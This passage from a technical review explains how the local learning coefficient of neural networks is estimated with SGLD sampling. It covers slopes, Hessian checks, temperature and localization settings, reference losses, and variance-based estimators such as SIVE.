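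The table gives some of the paper's results, from ten chains of 10,000 steps each at every critical point, with γ = 0.1. The number in each name is the number of corners of the polygon that the weight vectors form. A plus marks an unused input with a positive bias, and a minus marks a corner that a large negative bias has switched off. The losses of the 4-cornered points come from the paper's formula.

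| Critical point | Loss | Estimate (standard deviation) | Theoretical LLC | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁻ | 0.167 | 2.99 (0.35) | unknown | 0.000005 |
| 4⁺⁻ | 0.160 | 3.39 (0.65) | unknown | 0.000005 |
| 4⁺⁺⁻ | 0.153 | 4.10 (0.65) | unknown | 0.000005 |
| 5 | 0.069 | 7.71 (0.85) | 7 | 0.00005 |
| 5⁺ | 0.062 | 9.91 (1.27) | 8.5 | 0.00005 |
| 6 | 0.048 | 9.03 (0.59) | 8.5 | 0.00005 |

The smallest step size was 0.0000005, for the points with the highest loss. After T steps of size η, noise alone spreads each weight by about √(ηT), which is 0.07 for the smallest step size and 0.7 for the largest. The penalty alone would have allowed a spread of about 3, so the step size kept the draws near the critical point. Choosing it by hand therefore amounted to choosing a different localization for each group. On an ordinary checkpoint, such tuning would hide a slope, just as the filter would.

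### The most negative Hessian eigenvalues

Checking the Hessian for negative eigenvalues detects saddle points, which the gradient norm alone can't distinguish from minima. The Hessian of a large network is too big to store, but multiplying it by a vector takes only about as much computation as two gradients. The Lanczos algorithm can find the extreme eigenvalues from such products, often a few dozen.

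The quadratic formula gives no estimate if any Hessian eigenvalue is below −γ/(nβ). At nβ = 30, weakening the localization from γ = 300 to γ = 1 moves this threshold from −10 to about −0.03. Many small negative eigenvalues can also have a large total effect, so checking only the five most negative is not enough to rule one out.

The positive eigenvalues of the Hessian provide a consistency check on the LLC estimate. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an introduction to LLC estimation, notes that the rank of the Hessian gives a lower bound on complexity. At a local minimum, the LLC is at least half the number of positive eigenvalues. The invented checkpoint has 41, so a weakly localized estimate well below 20.5 would be a sign that something is wrong. In a real network, many eigenvalues are too close to zero to count reliably, so the bound is looser.

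Checking the Hessian can also fail. The loss w³ has zero gradient and zero curvature at the origin, but the origin is not a minimum because the loss falls on one side. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, can have points with no single Hessian. Chen and colleagues found this at their 4-cornered critical points, where the second derivatives depend on the direction of approach. In the simplest version, with four inputs, approaching from different sides suggests learning coefficients of 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5.

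### A temperature sweep

Unlike these checks, running the sampler at several temperatures can measure the loss gap ΔL directly, as long as the formula λ̂ ≈ λ − nβΔL holds. As nβ grows, the curvature part of the estimate levels off while the slope part keeps growing in proportion to nβ, so a plot of the estimate against nβ approaches a straight line that falls by ΔL for each unit of nβ.

For the invented checkpoint, the quadratic formula gives these values:

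| nβ | Curvature terms, γ = 1 | Slope term, γ = 1 | Estimate, γ = 1 | Estimate, γ = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.4 | −0.2 | 20.2 | 15.4 |
| 30 | 20.5 | −0.6 | 19.9 | 18.1 |
| 100 | 20.5 | −2.0 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| 300 | 20.5 | −6.0 | 14.5 | 15.6 |

With weak localization, the estimate falls by 4.0 as nβ increases from 100 to 300. Dividing this drop by the increase of 200 gives a loss gap of 0.02 between the checkpoint and the minimum below it, which is correct. Adding 300 × 0.02 to the estimate at nβ = 300 gives 20.5, the LLC of that minimum.

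Sampling error limits how small a gap the sweep can detect. Under the gamma distribution underlying the estimator, nβ times the loss of a single draw has a standard deviation of about √λ at any temperature, which is 4.5 in this example. With 100 independent draws, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.45. This would hide the difference between the first two rows, but not between the last two. The sweep therefore needs values of nβ large enough for nβΔL to clearly exceed the error, and these runs need smaller step sizes to remain stable.

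The fit also assumes that all the runs explore the same basin. *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* recommends varying the sampler's settings to see whether the estimate depends on them, but some of these dependencies have nothing to do with a slope. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns that too small an nβ can let chains cross into other basins, and that a larger nβ keeps them local but increases the sampling error because they move less. If the points do not lie near a line, no single ΔL fits them. A bend can come from basin crossing, from downward curvature or from a penalty that is still strong compared with the loss.

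### False reassurance

A hot sampler, a strong penalty or a short chain can make a checkpoint on a slope pass most of these checks.

The invented checkpoint looks excellent when sampled at a high temperature. At nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the trace rises by 0.66 and levels off, no draw has a lower loss than the checkpoint, and the estimate is 19.9. This is enough to conclude that the slope has little effect on this estimate, but not that the checkpoint is a minimum or that the estimate will stay the same at other temperatures.

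The last column of the table shows the effect of strong localization. The estimate rises from 15.4 at nβ = 10 to 18.7 at nβ = 100 because the penalty constrains the steep directions less. Up to that point the estimates show no sign of a gap, and a reader might even take the rise as evidence against one. The last two rows indicate a gap, but of 0.016 instead of 0.02. For chains that move to lower loss, Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10, a smaller step size and a longer chain. They warn that a larger γ can overwhelm the signal from the loss.

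Shrinking the step size without lengthening the chain also hides the slope. Suppose we run a chain from the invented checkpoint at nβ = 300 and γ = 1 with a step size of 10⁻⁶, for 1,000 steps, and average over the second half. The steep directions settle after about 70 steps, but the shallow one needs about 6,600. The estimate is about 19, although a long chain would give 14.5. The loss trace falls by only 0.0024 over the last 500 steps, which is too little to see by eye because the loss varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.015.

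A reader can easily check whether γ or the chain's length limited the drift in a published set-up. On a constant slope, a chain of T steps drifts as far as a penalty of strength 2/(ηT) would eventually allow. If 2/(ηT) is much larger than γ, the chain's length is the main limit. For an image classifier, Lau and colleagues used a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷, 3,000 steps and γ = 1, which gives about 3,300, so γ barely affected how far the draws went in flat directions. They also removed runs with negative estimates or divergent chains by hand. These runs were rare and did not change the shape of their curves, but readers cannot use the remaining runs to judge whether any checkpoints were on a slope.

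### What the DevInterp library provides

Most researchers compute LLC estimates with DevInterp, an open-source Python library from the research group Timaeus. Version 2.0 (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026) replaced the earlier interface. The main function returns the average estimate, the estimate for each chain and the loss at every step, including burn-in, so it is easy to plot the trace and compare chains. The sampler also stores the loss on every token. It can evaluate extra datasets at each draw, with a chosen number of batches, which reduces the noise in the search for the lowest loss.

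The description of version 2.0 lists no gradient or Hessian check and no automatic sweep, so a user has to write both checks and run the sweep by calling the function repeatedly with different values of nβ. The documentation for version 1 of Timaeus' *devinterp* package describes a tool that estimates the LLC over a grid of step sizes and inverse temperatures and plots the results. That version also has a function for the acceptance probability. The grid tool comes close to the sweep described above, but by default it averages only the last 50 steps of each chain, and the slope of the line is meaningful only if γ stays fixed and weak.

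The quick-start example in version 2.0 uses a step size of 0.001, nβ = 30, four chains and 200 draws. With one step per draw and no burn-in, 2/(ηT) is 10, so in flat directions the chain length would localize the draws more than a γ of 1 would. These are settings for a first run, and a healthy-looking trace under them is little evidence about small gaps. In *DevInterp*, version 1.2, van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) called LLC estimation "more of an art than a science". Snell and colleagues still warn that all sampling is sensitive to the settings, and refer users to a separate guide to choosing them.

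## Setting temperature and localization for a whole training run

A curve over training may cover a hundred checkpoints or more, so researchers usually want one pair of values for nβ and γ that works for all of them. These values keep the sampler stable, and they also set how sharply the loss must curve along a direction before that direction counts toward the estimate.

### The curvature cutoff

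The soft count of directions derived earlier for a quadratic minimum can be written as

λ̂ = ½ Σ h / (h + γ/nβ)

where the sum runs over the curvatures h and the ratio γ/nβ is the cutoff. A direction with ten times that curvature contributes 0.45, and one with a tenth of it contributes 0.045. Doubling both nβ and γ changes nothing.

The distribution of curvatures determines whether the choice of cutoff matters. The table compares two invented minima at γ = 300. The first has 40 directions with curvature 100 and is flat in all others. The second has ten directions at each of the curvatures 100, 10, 1, and so on downward.

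| nβ | Cutoff γ/nβ | Estimate, curvatures with a gap | Estimate, curvatures without a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 10 | 18.2 | 7.6 |
| 300 | 1 | 19.8 | 12.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 20.0 | 17.5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 | 20.0 | 22.5 |

The estimates in the first column level off at 20, which is the LLC. Those in the second grow by 5 with every tenfold increase in nβ until there are no directions left to count. Without a gap in the curvatures, the estimate counts the directions with curvature above a chosen cutoff, so two estimates are comparable only if they use the same cutoff.

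Published cutoffs differ widely. For the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, γ/nβ was between about 5 and 14. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) sampled Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with nine billion parameters, at nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000, which gives a cutoff of 167. (The purpose there was to measure how the model responds to changes in its data, but the localized posterior is the same.)

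Chen and Murfet arrive at a similar reading from the side of the data. They break a text distribution into components called modes and order them by strength. The simplest mode is a pair of adjacent tokens, whose strength is the square root of the pair's probability. They then compare the estimate under the full distribution with the estimate under a coarser one that keeps only the strong modes. For a constant step size, and leaving out small sampling errors, the two differ by at most

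nβ × [ QA / (γ/nβ − M) + 2B ]

A and B limit how much the gradient and the loss differ between the two distributions, Q limits the size of the gradient, and M limits the curvature. Raising nβ loosens the bound, and only a finer approximation of the data, with smaller A and B, tightens it again. Chen and Murfet therefore call the inverse temperature a "resolution dial". At higher nβ, rarer token pairs count toward the estimate.

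The quadratic formula suggests why. If some weights affect the loss only when a particular token pair occurs, the curvature they produce is proportional to the pair's frequency, so a pair ten times rarer needs a cutoff ten times lower.

The theorem proves less than the metaphor suggests. It shows that the estimates cannot differ much when the bound is small, but it does not show that they differ when the bound is large. The condition that the cutoff must exceed M may also fail in practice. Chen and Murfet used a cutoff of 30 on a large language model, and the nearest measurement they could find for comparison was a maximum curvature of 150 in a small image classifier.

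### Resolution, slope and distance

On a slope, the ratio γ/nβ no longer determines the estimate. Writing c for the cutoff, the slope term of one direction is

−nβ · g²(h + 2c) / (2(h + c)²)

so at a fixed cutoff its size is proportional to nβ. Take the direction with curvature 10 and gradient 1 from the earlier table. At nβ = 30 and γ = 300, its curvature term is 0.25 and its slope term is −1.125. At nβ = 3 and γ = 30, the curvature term is still 0.25 but the slope term is only −0.11. At nβ = 300 and γ = 3,000, it is −11.25.

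Lowering both settings together therefore keeps the resolution and weakens the effect of the slope, but it also moves the draws farther from the checkpoint. In a flat direction the draws spread by 1/√γ, which is 0.06 at γ = 300 and 0.18 at γ = 30. In a network with three million parameters, most of them in flat directions, this increases the total distance from the checkpoint from about 100 to about 320.

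A fine resolution needs a small γ/nβ, a weak slope effect needs a small nβ, and staying close to the checkpoint needs a large γ. No choice of γ and nβ achieves all three, so anyone estimating the learning coefficient along a training run has to compromise on at least one of them.

### Chains that are too loose or too tight

If γ is too small, the chain can leave the basin. Suppose the bottom of another basin is at distance D from the checkpoint and its loss is lower by δ. The localized posterior density there is exp(nβδ − γD²/2) times the density at the checkpoint. With nβ = 30, δ = 0.1 and D = 0.5, the exponent is −34.5 at γ = 300, so the density there is negligible. At γ = 1 the exponent is 2.9, so the density there is about 18 times higher than at the checkpoint, and a barrier between the basins only delays the crossing.

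*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* recommends raising nβ before adding any localization, because localization (γ) changes the distribution that the sampler draws from. The paper's derivation assumes a minimum, where this is sensible because a larger nβ makes barriers harder to cross. On a slope there is no barrier on the downhill side, so a larger nβ only strengthens the downhill drift.

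The same paper suggests estimating the LLC at several temperatures, fitting a line to the estimates against 1/log(nβ), and taking the intercept, which corrects for a multiplicity above 1. This method also fails when the checkpoint is on a slope. For the invented checkpoint in the previous section, the four estimates at γ = 1 give an intercept of about 13, while the LLC at its minimum is 20.5.

If γ is too large, the draws are little more than Gaussian noise around the checkpoint, as in the strongly localized runs on Pythia-1B. A test that needs little compute is to generate such noise directly, with variance 1/γ for each weight, and put its average loss into the estimation formula. For 40 directions with curvature 100 at nβ = 30, noise gives an estimate of 200 at γ = 300, while the sampler gives 18. At γ = 30,000, noise gives 2.0 and the sampler 1.8, so the sampler adds almost nothing to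 what noise alone gives.

The distance that the draws travel is a poor substitute for this test. In Cai's MNIST networks, the typical displacement was within about 1% of what the penalty alone would produce at every checkpoint where Cai compared the two. This is normal in a network with mostly flat directions, even when the chain responds to the loss. At a quadratic minimum, the average squared distance is (d − 2λ̂)/γ, so it falls clearly below the penalty-only value of d/γ only when λ̂ is a sizable fraction of d/2.

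Cai also varied the localization in the off-center runs on u²v² described earlier, again measuring the loss from the valley floor. With a radius of 0.05 (γ = 400), the estimate was 1.73, more than three times the LLC of 0.5, because the penalty held the draws on the side of the valley. The estimate was 0.33 with a radius of 0.2 and stayed between 0.39 and 0.40 for radii from 1 to 50.

Cai cautions against reading that last range, which covers a factor of 2,500 in γ, as a reliable plateau. By the exact formula for this loss, the value should have kept rising slowly, from about 0.41 to about 0.46. It probably didn't because the chain was too short. In 100,000 steps, an unconstrained weight could spread by only about 1, so weakening the penalty to allow a wider spread made no difference. An estimate that doesn't change with γ may only mean that the chain is too short for γ to matter.

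### Looking for a plateau

Researchers run the sampler over a grid of step sizes and inverse temperatures on a few checkpoints. They look for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stays constant, pick a setting in that range and use it for the whole run.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe how they chose these settings in unusual detail in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of input–output pairs, each generated by a hidden linear function. The number of different functions in the training data ranged from one to 32,768, plus an unlimited case. They ran the grid on a small set of checkpoints from different runs and training steps, with 500 steps of burn-in and 1,000 draws. Among the settings on the plateau, they chose the largest nβ, to get as close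 as possible to Watanabe's value, and then the largest step size, to keep the chains short. Their final settings were nβ = 30, a step size of 0.00005, γ = 0.01 and eight chains of 4,000 steps, with the first 2,500 steps of each discarded.

At step sizes above the plateau, the sampler overshoots in the steepest directions. It inflates the contribution of a direction with curvature h by a factor of 1/(1 − ηnβh/4) and diverges when ηnβh reaches 4. At step sizes below the plateau, the chain has too few steps to spread out in the shallower directions. A clean plateau therefore requires perhaps ten times as many steps as the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest one that should count. It also requires a gap in the curvatures below that shallowest one. Without a gap, each increase in step size brings in new directions and the estimate keeps rising.

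An estimate that stays flat across a range of step sizes is also some evidence against a slope. If the loss had a gradient of 0.2 along a direction with no curvature, that direction would contribute about −2.9 to the estimate with the settings of Carroll and colleagues, and about −5.9 with twice the step size. An estimate that falls steadily as the step size grows therefore suggests drift.

Their γ of 0.01 had almost no effect. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, 4,000 steps of this size restrain a chain in flat directions about as much as a penalty of strength 10, which is a thousand times stronger. The nominal cutoff γ/nβ is 0.0003, but a direction needs a curvature of at least 0.14 to reach half of its full contribution midway through the retained draws. The step size and chain length therefore determine how small a curvature these estimates can detect.

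The same is true of a sweep over training checkpoints by Ji and colleagues. They sampled one component of a language model at a time, with γ = 0.012 for an attention head and 0.025 for a feed-forward block. They averaged over only 160 steps, which has the same limiting effect as a γ of 500 for the heads and about 830 for the feed-forward blocks, so raising the nominal values a thousandfold would have had little effect. Estimates for the same head have the same resolution at every checkpoint, but estimates for a head and a feed-forward block have different resolutions.

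Carroll and colleagues checked their fixed setting at 25 checkpoints by comparing the average of the first tenth of the retained draws with the average of the last half. The two differed by less than 1% at 16 checkpoints and by less than 2% at 22. The differences were largest at the final checkpoints of runs with few functions, where the loss traces had not settled. The Geweke statistic, which measures the same kind of difference relative to the sampling noise, was far outside its accepted range for most chains. They disregarded it because they considered it too sensitive to trends with no practical effect. Disregarding it is easier to defend at the end of training than in the middle, where a small, persistent trend could mean that the chain is drifting down a shallow slope.

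The upper edge of the plateau is easier to see with some samplers than with others. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated coefficients for single attention heads over training at four step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.003. As in their deep linear tests, the RMSProp variant worked over a wider range than plain SGLD, and it returned undefined values when the step size was too large. Plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers with no obvious warning, so it makes sense to extend the grid for that sampler until the estimates clearly break down.

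A plateau shows only that the estimate is insensitive to one setting, which doesn't make it correct. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) used a firmer standard to narrow down the sampler's settings. It ran experiments on deep linear networks, where the LLC is known, and judged settings by how well they reproduced it. Settings chosen this way carry over to a nonlinear network only if its curvatures are similar, and a checkpoint in the middle of a run has no true LLC to tune toward.

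### One setting for the run, or one per checkpoint

The main argument for a single setting is that estimates depend so strongly on it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* varied only γ and the step size on one trained network. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude, and their relationship with γ was log-linear at every step size tried. The paper attributes this to the volume of parameters that the sampler can reach, which grows as localization weakens. The quadratic formula may give a more specific explanation. When the penalty outweighs the loss in every direction, the estimate is proportional to 1/γ, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Whichever explanation is right, the estimates did not plateau in γ, so there was no natural value to choose.

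They conclude that estimates are hard to compare with exact theoretical values, and that the sampler's settings must be held constant when comparing estimates with each other. They followed this rule when testing their own formula, which gives an LLC of ½K(3p − 1) for a network with K hidden units that learns addition modulo p. They checked whether the final estimate rose linearly with K and with p, which it did, but did not try to match the formula's exact value.

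The argument for retuning is that a fixed setting can fail during part of the run. Early on, the gradients are large and the chain may continue training the network. Later, the largest curvatures may have grown enough to make the sampler diverge. With a step size of 0.00005 and nβ = 30, this happens once the curvature reaches about 2,700, so a setting that works at step 1,000 may be unusable at step 100,000. The scale of the weights also changes during training, so the same γ allows a different change relative to that scale at each checkpoint.

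Retuning nβ or γ changes what the estimate measures. In the table of invented minima, raising nβ from 30 to 300 raises the estimate for the spectrum without a gap from 7.6 to 12.5, although the network is the same. If someone made this change halfway through a run, the curve would jump there, which would look like a developmental stage. Retuning only the step size and chain length is harmless in principle, because they affect how accurately the chain samples the localized posterior, not the posterior itself. But this holds only if the chain is long enough for γ to limit the drift. In the transformers of Carroll and colleagues, the chains were too short for this, so changing the step size would also have changed the resolution.

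Most recent work keeps the settings fixed across checkpoints. Carroll and colleagues call their fixed settings a compromise, chosen "to allow fair comparison" even if some checkpoints had not fully converged. Ji and colleagues calibrated on single heads at checkpoint 2,000 and scaled the settings by hand for larger components. Hitchcock and colleagues are stricter and recheck the loss traces at every checkpoint, but they leave open which tuning method is best.

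The effective temperature depends on the scale of the loss as well as on nβ, so fixing nβ does not necessarily fix the temperature. Ji and colleagues summed the loss over closing brackets only, but divided it by the total number of positions in the text. A set of strings with half as many closing brackets then has roughly half the loss, which has the same effect as halving nβ. Anyone comparing estimates across datasets also has to check this normalization.

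One compromise is to retune at each checkpoint by a rule fixed in advance. Cai ties the radius of the penalty to the typical size of a weight at each checkpoint, and reports results at half, one, two and four times that size. Between epochs 40 and 100 of the MNIST runs, the standard estimate rose by 48, 121, 261 and 417 at these four radii. It rose in all five networks at every radius, so the direction of the change did not depend on the radius. The size of the increase varied almost ninefold, so a reported increase means little without the radius.

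For a new training run, a researcher can reasonably calibrate nβ, γ, the step size and the chain length on checkpoints from the start, the period of fastest learning and the end, then keep them fixed for the whole run. Re-estimating the whole curve with a cutoff about ten times lower shows which rises and falls persist at both resolutions. If no single setting works for the entire run, the researcher can divide it into two parts and estimate several checkpoints near the boundary under both settings. The difference between the two estimates at the same checkpoint shows how much of any jump comes from the settings.

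## Choosing the reference loss or doing without one

With the sampler's settings fixed, an LLC estimate still depends on the loss that the estimator subtracts. Write a for the inverse temperature nβ and b for the reference loss. The estimate is

λ̂ = a ( E[L(w)] − b )

so at a = 10,000, raising b by 0.01 lowers the estimate by 100. The usual reference is the checkpoint's own loss, which at a local minimum is also the lowest loss nearby. On a slope it is not, and there are other values one could subtract. One can also estimate the coefficient from the variance of the sampled loss, which needs no reference.

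### Three possible reference losses

Subtracting the checkpoint's own loss makes the estimate too low by about *a* times the loss gap, and possibly negative. Researchers often respond by choosing sampler settings that keep the loss of the draws above the checkpoint's. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which estimates coefficients for reinforcement-learning agents, lists it as a pitfall when the sampler spends much of its time performing better than the checkpoint. Its final settings were nβ = 1,000, γ = 200 and 6,000 steps of size 10⁻⁶. By the 2/(ηT) rule, a chain this short restrains flat directions like a penalty of about 330, so the short chain also helps keep the draws close to the checkpoint. As noted earlier, such tuning can hide a slope in the loss at the checkpoint.

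Another option is to subtract the lowest loss that the chain recorded. The estimate then cannot be negative, because an average is never below the minimum. But it has two opposing biases. The lowest of many noisy values is too low, which makes the estimate too high. The chain may also never visit the bottom of the basin, which makes the reference too high and the estimate too low.

Cai shows how noise in evaluating the loss affects the estimate for u², whose learning coefficient is 1/2. The chain kept 70,000 draws, and the evaluation noise at each draw had a standard deviation of 0.00025 after averaging. The most negative of 70,000 such errors is about −0.0012, which could raise the estimate by up to 11.8 at a = 10,000. Subtracting the path minimum gave an estimate of 11.0, while subtracting the exact minimum gave 0.53. For u²v², the two estimates were 11.0 and 0.40.

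In a large network, the opposite bias can dominate. Suppose the basin has λ = 400. In units of 1/a, the draws have an average loss 400 above the bottom, with a standard deviation of 20. Even the lowest of 70,000 independent draws is only about 80 below the average, so using its loss as the reference would give an estimate of about 80 instead of 400.

The remaining option is to subtract the same loss, taken from the end of training, at every checkpoint. If the lowest loss in the basin below an early checkpoint is higher than this reference, the estimate is too high by the difference multiplied by the factor a. The excess comes from progress that training has yet to make. Because the reference is the same at every checkpoint, the curve is the average loss of the draws, rescaled and shifted. It will usually fall as training proceeds, even if the degeneracy of the landscape never changes.

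For this reference, Cai uses the lowest loss on the path sampled around the final checkpoint. The published estimates for the MNIST networks imply that it was about 0.0445, whereas the final checkpoint's own loss was 0.0163. After burn-in, the chains never returned to their starting loss. The lowest sampled loss was therefore a poor substitute for the loss at the bottom of the basin, even though noise had lowered it.

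### Estimating the coefficient from the variance

Under the gamma distribution behind the ordinary estimator, the excess loss of the draws has mean λ/a and variance λ/a². Therefore

λ̂ = a² Var[L(w)]

also recovers λ. Adding a constant to the loss does not change its variance, so there is nothing to subtract.

Imai proposed this estimator in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, starting from an older one that Watanabe gave in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. Watanabe's method runs the sampler at two inverse temperatures, a₁ and a₂, and the unknown lowest loss cancels in the difference:

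λ̂ = ( E₁[L] − E₂[L] ) / ( 1/a₁ − 1/a₂ )

For example, the invented checkpoint used above has a loss gap of 0.02, and the minimum below it has an LLC of 20.5. With γ = 1, the average loss of the draws exceeds the checkpoint's loss by 0.185 at a = 100 and by 0.048 at a = 300. Dividing the difference between these two values by 1/100 − 1/300 gives 20.5, whereas the ordinary estimates at these temperatures are 18.5 and 14.5. As the two temperatures approach each other, the ratio becomes the derivative of the average loss with respect to 1/a. For a localized posterior with fixed γ, this derivative is exactly a² Var[L].

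Imai proves that the variance estimator converges to the learning coefficient as the number of examples n grows, if β = c/log n for a constant c. The proof uses the standard assumptions of singular learning theory, including a bounded parameter space and a log-likelihood ratio that is analytic in the parameters. It applies to the whole posterior, which concentrates around the best parameters, and does not cover a chain that a penalty keeps near a point where the loss gradient is nonzero.

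In simulations with a mixture of two normal distributions, where the exact coefficient is 0.75, the average estimate was 0.835 with 50 examples and 0.764 with 1,000. The standard deviation was about 0.14 in both cases. Watanabe's method was much noisier when the two temperatures were 10% apart, with a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.0.

Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, compared the methods on a mixture of two Poisson distributions, where the coefficient is again 0.75. The variance estimator had a bias of only 0.004 but a variance of 0.017. Watanabe's method, with temperatures a factor of five apart, had a bias of 0.023 and a variance of 0.007. The variance estimator is also fragile, because an outlier's effect on a variance grows with the square of its size, whereas its effect on a mean grows only in proportion. In one run on a four-component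 normal mixture with a true coefficient of 1.25, a disturbance in the chain pushed the estimate to 4.07, while neighboring runs gave about 1.3.

Takio and Suzuki propose replacing Watanabe's second chain with the training loss of the model's averaged predictions. Their estimator also needs no reference loss, and it had the lowest variance in their tests (0.004). However, it requires samples at β = 1, where nβ equals the full number of examples, and such a large nβ would make the drift much worse on a slope.

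For a network, the main drawback of the variance estimator is the number of draws it needs. With K independent draws, the gamma distribution implies a standard error of √(λ/K) for the mean estimate and about λ√(2/K) for the variance estimate. For λ = 20.5 and 100 draws, these are about 0.45 and 3.1. The variance estimate needs roughly 2λ times as many draws to match the precision of the mean estimate, or about 2,000 times as many when λ = 1,000.

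### The variance on a slope

Removing the reference does not remove the effect of the slope. Suppose that the loss is exactly linear with gradient g. The penalty then gives the draws a variance of 1/γ in every direction, so the sampled loss has variance ‖g‖²/γ, and the variance estimate is

+a²‖g‖²/γ

As Cai points out, this is the mean estimate derived earlier without its minus sign.

For a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature h and gradient g contributes

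a²h² / (2(ah + γ)²) + a²γ²g² / (ah + γ)³

to the variance estimate, provided that ah + γ is positive. The first part is the curvature term and the second is the slope term. The table compares this with the mean estimate at a = 30 and γ = 300.

| Curvature h | Gradient g | Mean estimate, checkpoint's loss as reference | Variance estimate, curvature term | Variance estimate, slope term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
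| 100 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | −0.875 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| −5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In steep directions, the gradient barely affects the variance estimate. The draws settle near the bottom of the parabola, where the loss is nearly flat, so the checkpoint's height above the bottom no longer matters. With weak localization, the same holds in shallower directions. For the invented checkpoint at a = 300 and γ = 1, the variance estimate is 20.5 and the mean estimate is 14.5. The variance estimate here mostly reflects the minimum below the checkpoint, which the sampler has reached, rather than the checkpoint itself. At γ = 300, the variance estimate is 21.2, of which 1.5 comes from the slope.

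The slope affects both estimates equally in flat directions. When the penalty outweighs the loss in every direction and the gradient is not tiny, the variance estimate is close to a²‖g‖²/γ, so its curve over training would mostly track the squared length of the gradient.

The variance estimate also cannot be negative, so it lacks the warning sign that a negative mean estimate provides. Directions that curve downward increase it, so a saddle point can look like a complex minimum. A direction with h = −5 adds 0.5, as much as a very steep direction at a minimum, and one with h = −9 adds 40.5.

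### Removing the noise of minibatch evaluation

The formula a² Var[L] assumes that L is the exact loss on the full data, but most samplers record only the loss on a random batch. If the batch loss at fixed parameters has variance σ², the recorded losses have variance Var[L] + σ² on average, which adds a²σ² to the estimate. With σ = 0.05, this is 2.25 at a = 30 and 250,000 at a = 10,000. Batch noise does not bias the mean estimate, because the errors average out.

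Cai's Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE) measures this noise and subtracts it. The procedure is:

1. Start an SGLD chain at the checkpoint, and decide in advance which steps to keep, for example the last 70%.
2. At each retained state, draw N new evaluation batches and compute the loss on each one.
3. Record the average of the N losses and their sample variance s². The average still contains noise with variance of about s²/N.
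4. Move the chain with a gradient from a separate batch and with separate random noise.
5. At the end, compute the variance of the recorded averages across states, subtract the average of s²/N, and multiply the result by a².

On the loss u², the uncorrected variance gave an estimate of 6.83, of which the noise contributed 6.25. SIVE gave 0.58, and the exact value for a sampler with this step size is 0.55. For u²v², SIVE gave 0.43, compared with a calculated value of 0.42.

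Subtraction can produce negative values when the noise correction is inaccurate, and replacing these with zero biases the estimate upward. With this replacement, SIVE averaged 1.83 on u²v² using two batches per state. Using eight batches, it averaged 0.43 and had a standard deviation of 0.37 across runs. The standard deviation fell to 0.10 with 64 batches.

Cai proves that SIVE is unbiased given the states that the chain visited. Averaged over all possible evaluation batches, the estimate is exactly a² times the sample variance of the true losses at those states. This holds even if the noise differs from state to state or the chain has not converged, but the evaluation batches must be independent of everything that moves the chain. Lau and colleagues save computation by reusing the batch loss from each gradient step. This is fine for estimating a mean, but it violates the independence condition,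 and a single batch per state gives no way to measure within-state variance.

The theorem does not cover errors in the path, such as those from a large step size, noisy gradients or a chain that is too short. If the loss falls steadily by D over the retained draws, this trend alone adds (aD)²/12 to the estimate. At a = 10,000, a fall of 0.005 adds about 208, and this counts as genuine variance under the theorem. The slope term and the dependence on a and γ also remain. Interpreting the result as an LLC requires a stationary checkpoint, draws that stay in its neighborhood, and the low-temperature limit.

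SIVE also takes a lot of computation. In the MNIST runs, Cai evaluated 512 batches of 64 images at every step, or 32,768 images, while each gradient used 1,024. The whole training set has 60,000 images, so computing the exact loss would have taken less than twice as much evaluation and made the correction unnecessary. The method makes more sense for datasets that are too large to evaluate in full. With *DevInterp*, one run could provide the quantities needed for all of these estimates if the evaluation batches are independent of the gradient batches.

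### Five estimates from the same draws

The MNIST experiment shows how much these choices affect the estimates. Cai computed four other estimates from the same draws as the ordinary ones described earlier, with five chains per checkpoint. The table gives averages over the five networks, which were trained without momentum or weight decay.

| Epoch | Training loss | Checkpoint's loss as reference | Path minimum as reference | Final reference | Uncorrected variance | SIVE |
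|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 117 | 503 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 91 | 91 | 559 | 228 |

With the checkpoint's loss as reference, the estimate rises throughout and turns positive between epochs 8 and 9. With the path minimum or the final reference, it falls from epoch 1 to 40 and again from 40 to 100. SIVE falls by 86% to 88% to a minimum between epochs 37 and 49, depending on the network, and then rises by 28% to 39%. Between epochs 40 and 100, the estimate changes by +121 with the checkpoint reference, −26 with the path minimum and −412 with the final reference, while the uncorrected variance changes by −242 and SIVE by +48. Each of these changes has the same sign in all five networks.

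An author could use the checkpoint-reference curve to argue that complexity grows late in training, or the final-reference curve to argue the opposite. The curves have different directions because they measure different things, so a claim that the LLC rises or falls is incomplete unless it names the reference. If the author reports nβ and, for every checkpoint, the average sampled loss and the checkpoint's own loss, readers can recompute the mean estimate for any reference.

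The path-minimum curve adds little information beyond the uncorrected variance estimate. At each of the three epochs, it is about four times the square root of that estimate, as expected if the lowest recorded loss were in the far tail of a bell curve. The path-minimum estimate therefore mostly measures how widely the recorded loss fluctuates, including batch noise.

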